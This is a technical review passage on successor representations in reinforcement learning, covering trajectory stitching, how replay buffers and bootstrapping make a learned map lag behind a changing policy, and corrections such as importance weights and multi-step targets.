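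### Do agents benefit from the step-level blend?

In reinforcement learning, the ability to connect pieces of different trajectories is called "stitching", and A-M-D is a stitched route. Ghugare and colleagues tested whether agents trained on whole trajectories can follow such routes, using two methods, RvS and Decision Transformer. Both learn to imitate the stored action given the current state and a goal, which is a later state from the same trajectory. They learn policies rather than maps, but they draw their pairs of states from the same distribution as a trajectory-level blend.

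Ghugare and colleagues built new datasets for the test because they found that most of the start and goal pairs in D4RL, a standard set of maze datasets, already occur together in some training trajectory, so an agent can succeed there without stitching. In the new datasets, each data-collecting policy stays in one region of the maze, and the regions overlap slightly. The agent must then get from one region to another, and both methods did poorly at this. Ten times as much data barely helped Decision Transformer, and adding layers to its network made no difference.

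The failures were not complete, but a small experiment suggests that the partial success is not evidence that a large network can stitch by itself. In a five-state environment, 3 out of 10 training runs of Decision Transformer solved the stitching task by ignoring the goal and always taking the same action in the starting state. When Ghugare and colleagues changed the data so that the right action in that state depended on the goal, all 10 runs failed.

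Their remedy was to replace some of the goals. For each one, they find a nearby state in the dataset, possibly from another trajectory, and use a later state from that state's trajectory as the new goal. With this change, RvS improved on five of six maze tasks. Under certain smoothness assumptions, the new goals approximately follow the distribution of an agent that switches policy once per trajectory. Blends can therefore range from trajectory-level mixing, which never switches policy partway through, to step-level mixing, which may switch at every step. Ghugare and colleagues prove that allowing more switches never removes a reachable goal and may add some.

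Lawson and colleagues tested the objectives themselves on OGBench, a benchmark for reaching goals with simulated robots. Trajectories in the navigation datasets cross at most four maze cells, but the test routes are longer. Each agent learned by the same kind of imitation, goal-conditioned behavioural cloning, with one of the four objectives as an additional loss. The table gives average success rates as percentages.

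| Additional objective | Blend | Five state-based datasets | Three image-based datasets | All eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BYOL-γ | trajectory-level | 33 | 37 | 35 |
| TD-SR | step-level | 32 | 31 | 32 |
| TRA | trajectory-level | 26 | 28 | 27 |
| BYOL | next step only | 23 | 32 | 26 |
| None | – | 21 | 34 | 26 |

BYOL-γ beat TD-SR overall, which would be unexpected if the step-level blend mattered most for stitching. Nearly all of its lead comes from the image-based datasets, where TD-SR did worse than plain imitation. TD-SR had the best results in the two state-based ant mazes, where the state space is smaller. Bootstrapping can be unstable in large networks, and Lawson and colleagues attribute BYOL-γ's advantage in larger state spaces to its simpler training. TD-SR's lead over TRA depends partly on an extra input, the agent's first action. Without it, TD-SR's average falls to 28, one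 point above TRA's.

These results are weak evidence about which blend is better in itself, because the benchmark measures whether an agent reaches its goal, and none of the agents used a predictive map directly to choose actions. The objectives only shaped an encoding that the policy shared. A network that fits many policies' SRs with one encoding can place states close together even if they never occurred in the same run. The exact trajectory-level blend, which is zero for such pairs of states, may therefore be a poor description of what BYOL-γ learned.

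Lawson and colleagues report some evidence for this. They measured how well similarity between encodings tracked the shortest path through the maze and found correlations of 0.66 for BYOL-γ, 0.53 for TD-SR and 0.32 for TRA. Shortest paths are a rough test, though, since neither mixture predicts them.

### What the critic in contrastive reinforcement learning estimates

The two blends are easy to confuse even in careful work. Eysenbach, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Contrastive Learning as Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, train an agent to reach goals with a contrastive objective alone. The agent has a critic, a network that scores how likely a state g is to follow after action a in state s. During training, the critic learns to distinguish states that came later in the same trajectory from random ones. The best possible critic is

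f(s,a,g) = log [ p(g|s,a) / p(g) ],

where p(g|s,a) is the normalised discounted occupancy of g after s and a, and p(g) is how common g is among future states overall. Apart from scaling, p(g|s,a) is an SR that takes the first action as an extra input. The agent then picks the action with the highest score for its goal. Dividing by p(g) does not affect the choice, because it is the same for every action.

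The agent collects its data while pursuing many goals, and it behaves differently for each one. Eysenbach and colleagues therefore define the occupancy p(g|s,a) as an average over the goals the agent was pursuing, weighted by how likely each was given s and a. This average mixes whole trajectories, with the different goals corresponding to different policies. They state that the critic does not estimate how likely the agent is to reach g when it is trying to reach g.

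They also state that this averaged occupancy equals the occupancy of a single policy that mixes the goal-directed policies in each state, and they cite the literature on the classical theorem in support. Lemma 4.1 shows that this is not true in general. The theorem covers occupancy from the start of an episode, whereas the critic's occupancy is conditional on a state and an action.

In the junction example, suppose the agent pursues C and D equally often, always going through A to reach C and through B to reach D. In A, the averaged occupancy contains no visits to D, although the averaged policy would reach D half the time. The ideal score for D would therefore be the logarithm of zero, as if D were unreachable, even though it is two steps away. Conditioning on the action causes the same problem in S, where the two blends otherwise agree. An agent that has just chosen A must have been pursuing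 C, so the averaged occupancy after that choice also contains no visits to D.

The slip doesn't affect the definition of the critic or the experiments, but it matters if the critic is read as one policy's predictions. The convergence proof partly avoids the problem with a filter, which discards trajectory segments whose probability would have been very different had the agent been pursuing the state it actually reached. The agent's goal has little effect on the probability of the remaining segments, so the blends are nearly the same. But the filter could hurt performance in practice, and Eysenbach and colleagues left it out of their main experiments.

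Past policies enter the mixture through the replay buffer. Eysenbach and colleagues describe their method as on-policy because it only estimates values for the policy that collected the data. They add that in practice they take as many gradient steps per transition as standard off-policy algorithms do. These statements are compatible if "the policy that collected the data" means the mixture of all policies that contributed to the buffer. The critic is then on-policy for a mixture over goals and earlier versions of the agent, and only new data moves it towards the current version. Their formula averages only over goals, but averaging over versions works the same way.

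The method still performed well on D4RL's ant mazes. It beat every other method in the comparison, including two that use TD learning, on five of the six tasks. In one of the large mazes it succeeded in 48.6% of attempts, compared with 39.6% for the best TD method. Eysenbach and colleagues suggest that harder tasks like these may need larger networks more than TD learning. Given what Ghugare and colleagues later found about the D4RL mazes, the result is weak evidence on stitching, because a trajectory-level blend is sufficient if a start and a goal already occur together in some trajectory.

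*Hyperspherical Contrastive Representations Unlock Planning and Exploration* (Park, Son, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2026) uses the same quantity more carefully. It defines the "goal-averaged discounted occupancy" as an average over the goals the agent was pursuing, given the state and action, and does not equate this with the occupancy of a single averaged policy. Like the 2022 definition, it leaves out the averaging over earlier versions of the agent, although the agent again learns from a replay buffer that it keeps updating during training. The analysis uses one symbol for the policy that collected the data.

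Park and colleagues use these predictions to plan. Their agent places waypoints between its current state and a distant goal and scores each leg with the same learned function. It learned to build towers of up to eight cubes without rewards or demonstrations. To derive the waypoints, they assume that the future beyond a waypoint depends only on that waypoint. A trajectory-level blend need not satisfy this assumption. At the junction, its direct prediction from A to D is zero, but the legs from A to M and from M to D both have positive scores, so a planner that chains them finds the route. The plan can switch from one past policy to another at each waypoint, as in the intermediate blends of Ghugare and colleagues. An agent can therefore plan a stitched route even if each row of its map contains only futures that some past policy produced.

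## How far the map lags behind a changing policy

An agent that stores no experience still learns a somewhat outdated map, because each update closes only part of the gap between a row and its target. Suppose the agent's policy changes once and then stays fixed. Under the one-step TD rule with learning rate η, each visit to a state multiplies the old content of its row by 1 − η, so the old policy's weight after k visits is

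(1 − η)^k.

At η = 0.1, about 10% of the old estimate for a state remains after 22 visits to it. The decay depends on visits rather than elapsed time, so if the agent enters the state once every ten episodes, those 22 visits take about 220 episodes.

### Bootstrapping adds a delay at every step

This formula assumes that the row's target already reflects the new policy. That is true at the fork in the earlier example, because the agent stays in whichever arm it enters, so the rows for the arms never change. It is not true in a corridor that leads to the fork. The last corridor cell has only one exit, so the policy there cannot change, but the target for its row includes the fork's row, which is still out of date.

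Let e_k = (1 − η)^k be the old policy's weight in the fork's row after k runs, and u_k its weight in the row for the last corridor cell. In each run the agent updates the cell before the fork, so

u_(k+1) = (1 − η)u_k + ηe_k, which gives u_k = (1 − η)^k + kη(1 − η)^(k−1).

After 22 runs, u_k is 34%. For a cell m steps before the fork, the old policy's weight is the probability of at most m successes in k trials that each succeed with probability η. In the table, η is 0.1, the old policy turns left at the fork with probability 0.9, and the current policy does so with probability 0.1.

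| Row | Old weight after 22 runs | Left-turn probability implied by the row | Runs until old weight is below 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fork | 10% | 0.18 | 22 |
| One step before | 34% | 0.37 | 38 |
| Two steps before | 62% | 0.60 | 52 |

The map's row for the state two steps before the fork still assigns most future visits to the left arm, although the agent has turned right in about 90% of the last 22 runs. A state's row can therefore be out of date even if the policy in that state never changed.

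Monte Carlo learning takes its target entirely from the latest run, so its lag doesn't grow with distance from the fork. At η = 0.1, the old policy's weight falls to 10% after 22 visits in every row. With bootstrapping, each extra step from the fork adds 1/η, or ten, visits to the average delay.

### Old transitions in the buffer

A replay buffer adds its own delay. In a full first-in, first-out buffer of N transitions, the share of new data is n/N after n steps under the new policy, and it reaches 100% when n = N. The mean age of the stored transitions is about N/2 steps. (In any one state the share also depends on how often each policy visited it.)

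Some agents instead store a random sample of their whole history, with every past step equally likely to be included. If the policy changed after t steps, the new policy's share of the store after n more steps is only n/(t + n), regardless of the store's size. The table compares the two kinds of store, each holding 100,000 transitions, for a policy that changed after a million steps, assuming the old and new policies visit the fork equally often.

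| Steps since the change | First in, first out: new share | μ(left) | Random sample: new share | μ(left) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10% | 0.82 | 1% | 0.89 |
| 20,000 | 20% | 0.74 | 2% | 0.88 |
| 50,000 | 50% | 0.50 | 5% | 0.86 |
| 100,000 | 100% | 0.10 | 9% | 0.83 |
| 1,000,000 | 100% | 0.10 | 50% | 0.50 |

A first-in, first-out buffer as large as the whole training run never deletes anything, so it has the same mix as the random sample. Korniak, Czarnecki and colleagues (2026) trained some agents this way in *When Does Non-Uniform Replay Matter in Reinforcement Learning?*, with a million steps of training and room for a million transitions. A map learned by uniform replay in such a run would average over the agent's entire history.

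In *Revisiting Fundamentals of Experience Replay*, Fedus, Ramachandran and colleagues (2020) measure the age of stored data in learning updates rather than steps. A standard Atari agent stores a million transitions and updates its network once every four steps, so its oldest data come from a policy 250,000 updates old. They treat age as a loose proxy for how much the policy has changed, because an agent that cycles through a few policies may have old data that match its current behaviour.

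The buffer usually causes a much longer delay than the learning rate. Suppose an agent visits 100 states equally often and replays 32 transitions per step from a buffer of 100,000. Each row then gets 22 updates in about 70 steps, while replacing the buffer's contents takes 100,000 steps. The table therefore stays close to the SR of the buffer policy, and most of its lag behind the current policy comes from the lag in the buffer policy.

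Many deep reinforcement learning agents also bootstrap from a target network, a slowly updated copy of the main network that keeps the targets steady. After each update, the copy moves a fraction τ of the way towards the main network. Korniak and colleagues use τ = 0.005 for two of their three algorithms. At that rate, the old parameters' weight in the copy takes 460 updates to fall below 10%. In a table with such a copy, each bootstrapped step would add about 200 updates to the average delay, so a state ten steps before the change would lag by an extra 2,000 updates. A neural network's predictions may not follow this schedule exactly, because they are not linear in its parameters.

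Other agents keep the copy fixed for many updates and then refresh it all at once. Bai, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Functional Critics for Off-Policy Actor-Critic*, analyse this version for value learning with linear features. Their bound on the squared value error includes the term 3γ^(2T)/(1 − γ)², where T is the number of refreshes. This term shrinks to 1% of its initial size after 22 refreshes for γ = 0.9, but after 230 for γ = 0.99. The bound does not cover errors in the SR.

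### When the old transitions are gone

Once the buffer has deleted an old policy's last transition, the map can catch up in states the agent still visits. In a state the agent has abandoned, the buffer has no transitions left to replay, so the state's row in a TD table stays at its last value, with nothing to mark it as out of date. An agent that computed M from counts of the transitions in its buffer would instead have no estimate for that state.

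A frozen row may differ from the old policy's SR. The agent keeps replaying its old steps out of the abandoned room until they are deleted from the replay buffer. Each of these replays bootstraps from the row for a state outside the room, which the agent may still be updating. The frozen row can therefore combine old choices inside the room with more recent behaviour outside it. After the deletion, changes outside the room no longer affect the row.

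Frozen rows rarely affect the rest of the table while the agent stays away. A first-in, first-out buffer deletes each step into the room before the step that followed it, because the entering step is older. Once the entering steps are gone, no stored transition from outside the room bootstraps from a frozen row. But if something forces the agent back into the room, the update for the new entering step uses the frozen row in its target again before the agent has corrected that row.

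A neural network's predictions share parameters, so none of its rows is frozen. Without data from the abandoned state, the network's prediction there depends on how it generalises and may drift to values that match no policy.

### From stale transitions to errors in the map

The effect of stale data on the map has an exact formula if the table has settled at the SR of some transition matrix P_map, as it does under uniform one-step replay that keeps pace with the buffer. Let P_now be the current policy's transition matrix. Since M_map^-1 = I − γP_map and M_now^-1 = I − γP_now,

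M_map − M_now = M_now (M_now^-1 − M_map^-1) M_map

= γ M_now (P_map − P_now) M_map.

M_now weights each state by how often the current policy visits it. The middle factor is the error in the next-step probabilities in that state, and M_map carries that error into all the map's later predictions. Outdated choices in a state that the current policy cannot reach from s do not affect row s.

A bound on the error follows from the row totals. Let δ(x) be the sum of the absolute differences between row x of P_map and row x of P_now, and let δ be the largest of these sums. Every row of an SR sums to 1/(1 − γ), so in every row the absolute differences between the two SRs add up to at most

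γδ/(1 − γ)².

At γ = 0.9, the bound is 90δ. Each SR row sums to 10, so two rows can differ by at most 20 in total. The bound is therefore uninformative once δ exceeds 0.22, which happens when 11% of the next-step probability has moved in any one state. At γ = 0.99, the bound becomes uninformative when 1% has moved.

At the fork, the buffer policy goes left with probability 0.74 and the current policy with 0.1, so δ = 1.28. The bound is 115, but the actual difference between the rows is 11.52. It is so loose because it assumes that the agent meets the largest error at every step, whereas the agent passes the fork once. A tighter bound for row s weights each state by the current policy's visits:

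(γ/(1 − γ)) Σ_x M_now(s,x) δ(x).

For the fork this gives 9 × 1 × 1.28 = 11.52, which is exactly right.

The simple bound is more useful for small errors in states where the agent stays. Suppose the current policy never leaves a state, but 1% of the stored choices there lead to another state with no way back. At γ = 0.9, the map predicts 9.17 visits to the first state instead of ten, so the old transitions misplace 8% of the predicted visits. The row difference is 1.65, close to the bound of 1.8.

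Neither bound covers a trajectory-level blend, which need not be the SR of any transition matrix.

### Replaying recent transitions more often

An agent can reduce the lag without a smaller buffer by replaying recent transitions more often. Korniak and colleagues use a sampler that draws the transition at position i, counted from the oldest, with probability proportional to

2^(αi/(N − 1)).

With their setting of α = 10, the newest transition in a full buffer is 1,024 times as likely to be drawn as the oldest. On a scale from 0 for the oldest transition to 1 for the newest, expected recency is 0.5 under uniform replay and 0.857 under this sampler.

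Recency weighting changes which policy a state-to-state map describes, as does any sampling preference among transitions from the same state. With this weighting, new data that fill 20% of the buffer make up 75% of the samples. The implied probability of a left turn at the fork is then 0.30, compared with 0.74 under uniform replay and 0.1 under the current policy.

The correction also works in states the agent seldom visits, as long as the buffer holds some recent data from them. In the two-room example, half the buffer came from each policy, but the left room had 90 old visits and only ten new ones. If the old data fill the older half of the buffer, each new visit gets 32 times the average weight of an old one. The map's probability for the upper door then falls from 0.82 to 0.28, compared with a current value of 0.1. If there were no new visits to the left room, the probability would stay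 at 0.9 regardless of the weights.

Korniak and colleagues tested their sampler on simulated humanoid robots. On 29 tasks where agents collected data much faster than they learned from it, the sampler sped up learning by up to 1.35 times compared with uniform replay. On a benchmark of 20 tasks where agents replayed each transition many times, it improved performance by only 1.2%. They also varied the amount of replay directly, from two updates per step to one every 16 steps, and the sampler's advantage grew as replay became scarcer. Their explanation is that with plenty of replay, uniform sampling also draws recent transitions often.

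This pattern should not carry over to the lag of a predictive map learned with the plain TD rule. More uniform replay brings the map closer to the SR of the buffer policy but doesn't change the buffer policy itself. Also, the agents in these experiments learned values by bootstrapping from their current policy's actions, and Korniak and colleagues measured returns and success rates, not SR error.

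Returns are a poor measure of SR error. If both arms of the fork gave the same reward, the map with a row difference of 11.52 would still give the fork the correct value.

Similar methods have reached the training of language models. Prioritised replay works badly there, according to Ma, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Freshness-Aware Prioritized Experience Replay for LLM/VLM Reinforcement Learning*, because the policy changes so quickly that stored priorities go out of date. They multiply the priority of each stored trajectory by exp(−age/τ), where τ is now a decay constant in training steps. A priority halves every τ ln 2 steps. (The sampling probability halves more slowly if the prioritisation exponent is below 1.)

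To justify the exponential, Ma and colleagues show that n old samples, reweighted to match the current policy, are worth at most n·exp(−D) fresh ones. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much the two policies differ. They then assume that D grows in proportion to a sample's age, which they acknowledge is a heuristic. Across eight tasks, they report higher task scores than training without replay, including gains of 46% on a search task and 367% on the puzzle game Sokoban. Prioritised replay without the decay consistently did worse. Because the method replays whole trajectories, a map learned from its samples by Monte Carlo would be a trajectory-level blend with more weight on recent policies.

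*Debiased Model-based Representations for Sample-efficient Continuous Control* (2026) also combines TD-error priorities with a decay with age, so the agent replays the newer of two transitions with the same error more often. But age is only a proxy for how far the policy has moved. *Headroom-Drift Replay* (2026) selects stored data by measured drift in the policy, and the data it used were only slightly more recent than the store as a whole (mean staleness of 2.67 compared with 3.32).

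### Fresh data or varied data

Favouring recent data leaves fewer samples to average over, so the estimates become noisier. *Characterizing Replay Retention Under Dynamics Shift in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the trade-off with a simple model. An agent estimates one number from n_o old observations and some fresh ones, all with noise variance σ², and the old observations are off by an amount d. If each old observation gets weight β relative to a fresh one, the mean squared error is smallest at

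β = σ²/(σ² + n_o d²).

The model describes a changing environment, but the same calculation applies to how often a changing policy makes a given choice. Suppose an agent has data from 800 old visits to a fork where its current policy turns left with probability 0.1, so σ² is about 0.09. If the old policy turned left with probability 0.11, the best weight is about 0.5, and the old data are worth keeping. If that probability was 0.9, the best weight is about 0.0002, and the agent should ignore the old data.

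How recent the data must be therefore depends on how fast the policy is changing. Zheng, Xie and Feng (2021), in *On the Convergence of Experience Replay in Policy Optimization*, prove a related result for policy gradients, the estimates an agent uses to improve its policy directly. Their bound on the bias grows with the age of the data and the size of the policy updates since it was collected. With a fixed buffer size and shrinking updates, the bias disappears in the long run. They also say the buffer may grow as fast as k^r, where k counts iterations and the updates shrink like k^−r, but at that rate their bound levels off, so the buffer has to grow more slowly for the bound to vanish. *Policy as Data* describes the same trade-off in its own algorithm, where a short replay window raises the variance and a long one can bias the result towards older policies.

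Similarly, if the policy settles, even a predictive map that always lags by 50,000 steps should approach the current policy's SR in the states the agent keeps visiting. The bias result does not establish this, because it concerns gradients rather than SR error.

Fedus and colleagues tried to separate the effects of fresh data and varied data in experiments on 14 Atari games. They independently varied the replay buffer's capacity and the age of the oldest policy represented in it. They then compared median scores with those of a standard agent, whose buffer held a million transitions and whose oldest data came from a policy 250,000 updates old.

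| Change from the standard agent | Change in median score |
|---|---|
| Oldest policy ten times younger | +16.9% |
| Oldest policy ten times older | −56.8% |
| Buffer ten times larger | +18.3% |
| Buffer ten times smaller | −70.0% |

Fresher and more varied data both seem to help, but the comparison is confounded because agents with younger or larger buffers also collected more experience for the same number of learning updates. In two games with rare rewards, agents with a very large buffer did worse when their data were fresher, apparently because the newest policies alone did not find the rewards. The experiment measured game scores, so it doesn't show which buffer would give the most accurate map.

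Bai and colleagues analyse the trade-off mathematically, again for value error. One part of their bound comes from the finite buffer, and uniform replay minimises it by using old and new data equally. Another part comes from the limited number of updates, and favouring recent data can reduce it when those data better cover the situations the current policy meets. They tested a sampler based on this analysis on two simulated robots, measuring returns. It improved learning on a running dog. On a running humanoid, it did not help when used from the start, so they delayed it in three of four runs and present the result as a diagnostic rather than a controlled comparison.

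Their case for uniform replay depends on the update rule. The update they analyse takes the next action from the current policy, so an old transition is still valid evidence about that policy. The plain SR update has no policy term, so uniform replay only reduces noise in the estimate of the buffer policy's SR.

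## Updates that make the map describe a chosen policy

A stored transition records that an old policy chose action a in state s and that the environment then led to s'. The current policy may choose differently, but the environment still responds to a in s as it did then, so the transition is still good evidence of what follows after the agent takes a. To use it this way, the agent needs a map with a separate row for each action.

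In this state-action SR, M(s,a,j) is the expected discounted number of visits to j by an agent that starts in s, takes a, and follows its policy from the next state onwards. The policy's choice in s matters only when the agent averages the rows,

M(s,j) = Σ_a π(a|s) M(s,a,j),

and it can use its current probabilities for that. At the fork, where the buffer goes left with probability 0.74 and the current policy with probability 0.1, the row for a left turn has nine expected visits to the left arm, and the row for a right turn has nine to the right arm. The stored turns train these two rows, but their proportions do not affect them. Averaging the rows with the current probabilities gives 0.9 and 8.1 visits, which is the current policy's map.

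### The choice of next action

Old behaviour can still enter the map through the next state. The TD update for a state-action SR is

M̂(s,a,j) ← M̂(s,a,j) + η [ 1(s = j) + γM̂(s',a',j) − M̂(s,a,j) ],

which requires an action a' to take in s'. The agent can look up what it did next in the recorded run, draw an action from its current policy, or pick the action with the highest estimated value. With the same buffer, these choices lead to different maps.

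| Next action a' | What a table converges to |
|---|---|
| The one in the recorded run | a blend of past policies |
| Drawn from the current policy π | the SR of π |
| Greedy for a given reward | the SR of an optimal policy for that reward |

The recorded next action gives something close to the SR of the buffer policy μ, but not always exactly that. Among the stored visits to s' that came from taking a in s, the frequency of each next action is

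ν(a'|s,a,s') = Σ_i n_i(s) π_i(a|s) π_i(a'|s') / Σ_i n_i(s) π_i(a|s).

This update weights each past policy by how often it took a in s, whereas μ weights it by how often it visited s'. In the junction example, where the old policy went S-A-M-C and the current one goes S-B-M-D, only the old policy stepped from A to M, and it always chose C next. The update therefore predicts 0.81 visits to C from A and none to D, as the trajectory-level blend does. If the agent had to walk through one more state between M and the exits, the step before the choice would be the same under both policies, and the prediction from A would split evenly between C and D, as in the step-level blend. In effect, the map describes an agent that remembers only its last state and action. To get the SR of μ exactly, the agent can draw a' from all its stored choices in s', regardless of how it got there.

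If the agent draws a' from its current policy, the average target for an entry is

1(s = j) + γ Σ_s' T(s'|s,a) Σ_a' π(a'|s') M̂(s',a',j).

No past policy appears in this expression. As with the state-to-state table, each update multiplies the errors it carries over by γ, so the state-action SR of π is the only table that satisfies the equation. The buffer affects only how often each row is updated. Convergence requires π to stay fixed, the learning rate to shrink suitably, and the agent to keep replaying every state-action pair that π can lead to. *Learning Successor Features the Simple Way* (Chua, Ghosh and colleagues, 2024) gives this as the standard update for successor features. An agent can average over all actions in s' instead of drawing one, which removes some noise.

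The greedy version appears in Madarasz and Behrens (2019), *Better transfer learning with inferred successor maps*. With w(j) as the reward in state j, the agent uses

a' = argmax_b Σ_j M̂(s',b,j) w(j).

Multiplying the whole update by w and summing over j turns it into an update for values, Q̂(s,a) = Σ_j M̂(s,a,j) w(j):

Q̂(s,a) ← Q̂(s,a) + η [ w(s) + γ max_b Q̂(s',b) − Q̂(s,a) ].

This is Q-learning, so the values converge to the optimal ones for w under the usual conditions. Once the greedy actions stop changing, the map converges to the SR of the optimal policy they define. If two actions are equally good, the values can settle while the map keeps changing. At a fork whose arms have equal value, small errors can keep switching the greedy choice, which moves the predicted visits between the arms without affecting any value.

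The policy in a greedy map need not be the one the agent follows. An agent that takes a random action 10% of the time still learns the map of an agent that never explores. (In *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations*, the main network picks the greedy action but an older copy supplies the prediction for it, so the two can also be slightly out of step.)

Chua and colleagues go further by training the successor features ψ only through the values they imply. Their loss compares ψ·w with the observed reward plus the discounted greedy value of the next state. They state that minimising it, together with a loss for predicting rewards, also minimises the standard successor-feature loss. With a single reward vector w, though, zero loss only requires the errors in ψ, weighted by w, to sum to zero. If w gives a feature zero weight, ψ could predict any amount of that feature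 without affecting the loss. Good values are therefore weak evidence that such a map describes the greedy policy.

### The current policy's occupancy from old episodes

Some objectives depend directly on where the agent spends its time, such as spreading its visits widely or matching an expert's. For these, the agent needs the occupancy of its current policy. *The Geometry of Nonlinear Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that occupancy and the SR are equivalent up to the starting distribution. Averaging the SR's rows over the possible starting states gives the occupancy.

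Lin, Magd and Vaswani (2026), in *Provably Efficient Concave Utility Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, point out that averaging the features in a replay buffer does not give a valid estimate of it, because several past policies collected the data. Their remedy, backward feature regression, applies the same idea as drawing a' from the current policy, in episodes of fixed length without discounting. Let g_t(s) be the expected features at a later step h if the agent is in s at step t and follows π from there. At step h itself,

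g_h(s) = Σ_a π_h(a|s) φ(s,a),

which the agent can calculate without any data. It then works backwards with

g_t(s) = Σ_a π_t(a|s) E[ g_(t+1)(s') | s, a ].

The expectation depends only on the environment, so the agent estimates it by regression on transitions from all past policies. The probabilities π_t(a|s) come from the current policy. At step 1, the agent averages the result over its stored starting states, which is valid because they were all drawn from the same distribution.

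The method needs only one new episode per policy update, whereas the on-policy version needs a batch of them. Lin and colleagues prove that the number of episodes needed to reach a target error ε grows as ε^−2 instead of ε^−4, ignoring logarithmic factors and an error from restricting the class of policies. Halving the target error therefore multiplies the number of episodes needed by about 4 instead of 16. The proof assumes that the transition probabilities are linear in known features.

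How much old data help depends on which state-action pairs they cover, because the error bound adds up each regression's uncertainty at the pairs the current policy visits. If each pair has its own feature, that uncertainty is proportional to 1/√(1 + n), where n is the number of stored visits to the pair at that step. A pair with 99 stored visits therefore contributes a tenth as much to the bound as a pair with none.

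### Why a state-to-state map needs weights

A state-to-state SR has no action to choose in s'. Its row for s' already averages over the actions there, and its row for s averages over whatever the stored actions in s were. Replacing the next action is therefore not an option. The agent has to correct the choice it made in s, by multiplying the TD error for each stored transition by an importance weight,

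ρ = π(a|s) / μ(a|s).

At the fork, left turns get a weight of 0.1/0.74 = 0.135 and right turns get 0.9/0.26 = 3.46. Since 74% of stored turns go left, their total weight is 0.74 × 0.135 = 0.1, which is the current policy's probability of turning left. The map then converges to the current policy's SR if the buffer contains every action that policy takes. The agent also has to store its actions, which the plain update doesn't require.

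The same problem occurs with values. In *Revisiting Critic Estimation in Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms*, Kleuker, Ponse and colleagues (2026) study an algorithm that trains a policy (the actor) alongside a network that estimates values (the critic), and rewards the policy for staying somewhat random. The usual critic takes a state and an action as input, so old transitions are valid training data for it. One of their variants also learns a value for each state from the stored actions without reweighting them, and they note that this is the value under the policy that collected the data.

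Importance weights can make learning noisy. A common rule of thumb estimates the equivalent number of unweighted samples by dividing the square of the sum of the weights by the sum of their squares. By this measure, 1,000 stored visits to the fork are equivalent to about 320 unweighted visits. The agent could instead divide by the probability under the policy that made each choice, which gives weights of 9 for the old policy's right turns, 0.11 for its left turns and 1 for all the current policy's turns. This is also correct on average, but it lowers the equivalent number to about 150.

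The rule is too pessimistic for this fork. Left turns are rare under the current policy and produce the largest errors, so it helps that the buffer has many of them. Near the correct map, the weighted errors have a variance of 3.4, compared with 7.3 for fresh data from the current policy. Reweighting increases the variance when the buffer has few examples of what the policy now does often. If only 1% of the stored turns went right but the current policy went right half the time, right turns would get a weight of 50, and the variance would be about 25 times that of fresh data. With η = 0.1, a single right turn would also move the row by five times the distance to its target, so the agent would need a much smaller learning rate.

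Monte Carlo learning has to correct for every later choice in a run, so it multiplies the weights for those choices. The denominator should be the probability of the whole run under the policy that produced it. Multiplying μ's frequencies instead would treat the run as if the agent had switched policies along the way. Suppose a route has five forks like this one. The current policy turns right at all five in 59% of its runs, but the old policy did so in one run out of 100,000, so that run gets a weight of about 59,000. Without that run, the old runs provide almost no information about the current policy's most common route.

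### Multi-step targets

An n-step target takes more of the future from the recorded run before it bootstraps. For a state-action SR it is

Σ_k γ^k · 1(s_{t+k} = j) + γ^n Σ_b π(b|s_{t+n}) M̂(s_{t+n},b,j), with k running from 0 to n − 1.

With n = 1, this is the update that takes the next action from π. A larger n passes information back faster, reducing the delay from bootstrapping, but it uses stored actions for the first n steps. The first stored action does no harm, because the row is for that action, but the current policy might not choose the other n − 1.

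An n-step target reflects the current policy after step n only if the row it bootstraps from already describes that policy. That row is also learned from n-step targets, so the settled map describes an agent that uses its current policy for one decision in n and old policies for the rest. In a corridor that leads to the fork, with n = 3, the targets for the cells one and two steps before the fork include the stored turn, so their rows imply a left turn with probability 0.74. The cell three steps before bootstraps at the fork and gets the current policy's correct probability of 0.1. The cell four steps before bootstraps from the cell one step before the fork, so it also gets 0.74. This pattern repeats along the corridor, so only every third cell is correct and the others still reflect the old policies in the buffer.

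Many algorithms instead use a λ-return, which averages the targets for all n, with weights that shrink by a factor of λ per step. This spreads the bias evenly. If a single policy b collected the data, and runs are long enough, each later action in the settled map comes from b with probability λ and from π otherwise. So the map is the SR of

λb + (1 − λ)π.

If b goes left at the fork with probability 0.74, every corridor cell implies a left turn with probability 0.42 for λ = 0.5 and 0.68 for λ = 0.9. The error in the next-step probabilities is λ times what it would be if the agent used only stored actions. This error also grows with the age of the data, to the extent that older policies differ more from the current one. The formula is only approximate for data from several policies, because each recorded segment follows one policy throughout.

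Agents can correct multi-step targets with importance weights, or with trace cutting, which reduces the influence of the recorded run after actions that the current policy would be unlikely to take. Kleuker and colleagues tested training without either correction. They trained soft actor-critic agents on λ-returns from replayed segments and compared them with the standard one-step version and with agents that computed λ-returns from fresh data only. They ran about 27,000 training runs across 14 tasks, with settings drawn randomly from ranges centred on a configuration tuned for the standard version.

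On the seven tasks with continuous actions, mostly simulated robots, the agents with uncorrected segments did best. They had the largest share of settings that reached each score threshold, and the highest peak score on five of the seven tasks. Using one configuration for all tasks lowered their scores by 13.8% from their peak, compared with 17.5% for the standard version and 37.9% for PPO, a popular on-policy algorithm. On the seven tasks with discrete actions, no variant improved on the standard version.

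Fresh-data agents used recorded segments of 8 to 32 steps and replay agents used 32 to 256, and neither group improved consistently with longer segments. Increasing λ, which gives more weight to long returns, did not help either. Of its 16 estimated effects, only two were distinguishable from zero, and both were negative. At 32 steps, the only length both groups used, replay agents still did better. But they also used larger batches and a different update schedule, so Kleuker and colleagues do not claim to have isolated the effect of stale data.

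The study is good evidence that uncorrected replay can work for control. But it measured returns, which are weak evidence of a predictive map's accuracy, and did not test which policy's values the critics had learned.

### Separate maps for separate contexts

An agent can keep several maps instead of correcting one whenever the policy changes. Madarasz and Behrens argue that a single SR still reflects old goals because of the policy it was learned under, and that it represents states off the old routes poorly. Their algorithm, the Bayesian Successor Representation, groups similar reward patterns into a flexible number of contexts, each with its own map. At each step, the agent samples a map according to each context's estimated probability and uses that map to choose an action.

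The replay buffer has a compartment for each map, and the agent stores each transition in the compartment of the map used to choose the action. The greedy update supplies its own next action, so old choices would stay out of the predictions even without these compartments. The compartments mainly affect which states the agent replays for each map. The maps stay distinct because the agent updates each one mostly when that map's context seems to apply. An update under another context's rewards would use that context's greedy actions and pull the map towards a different policy.

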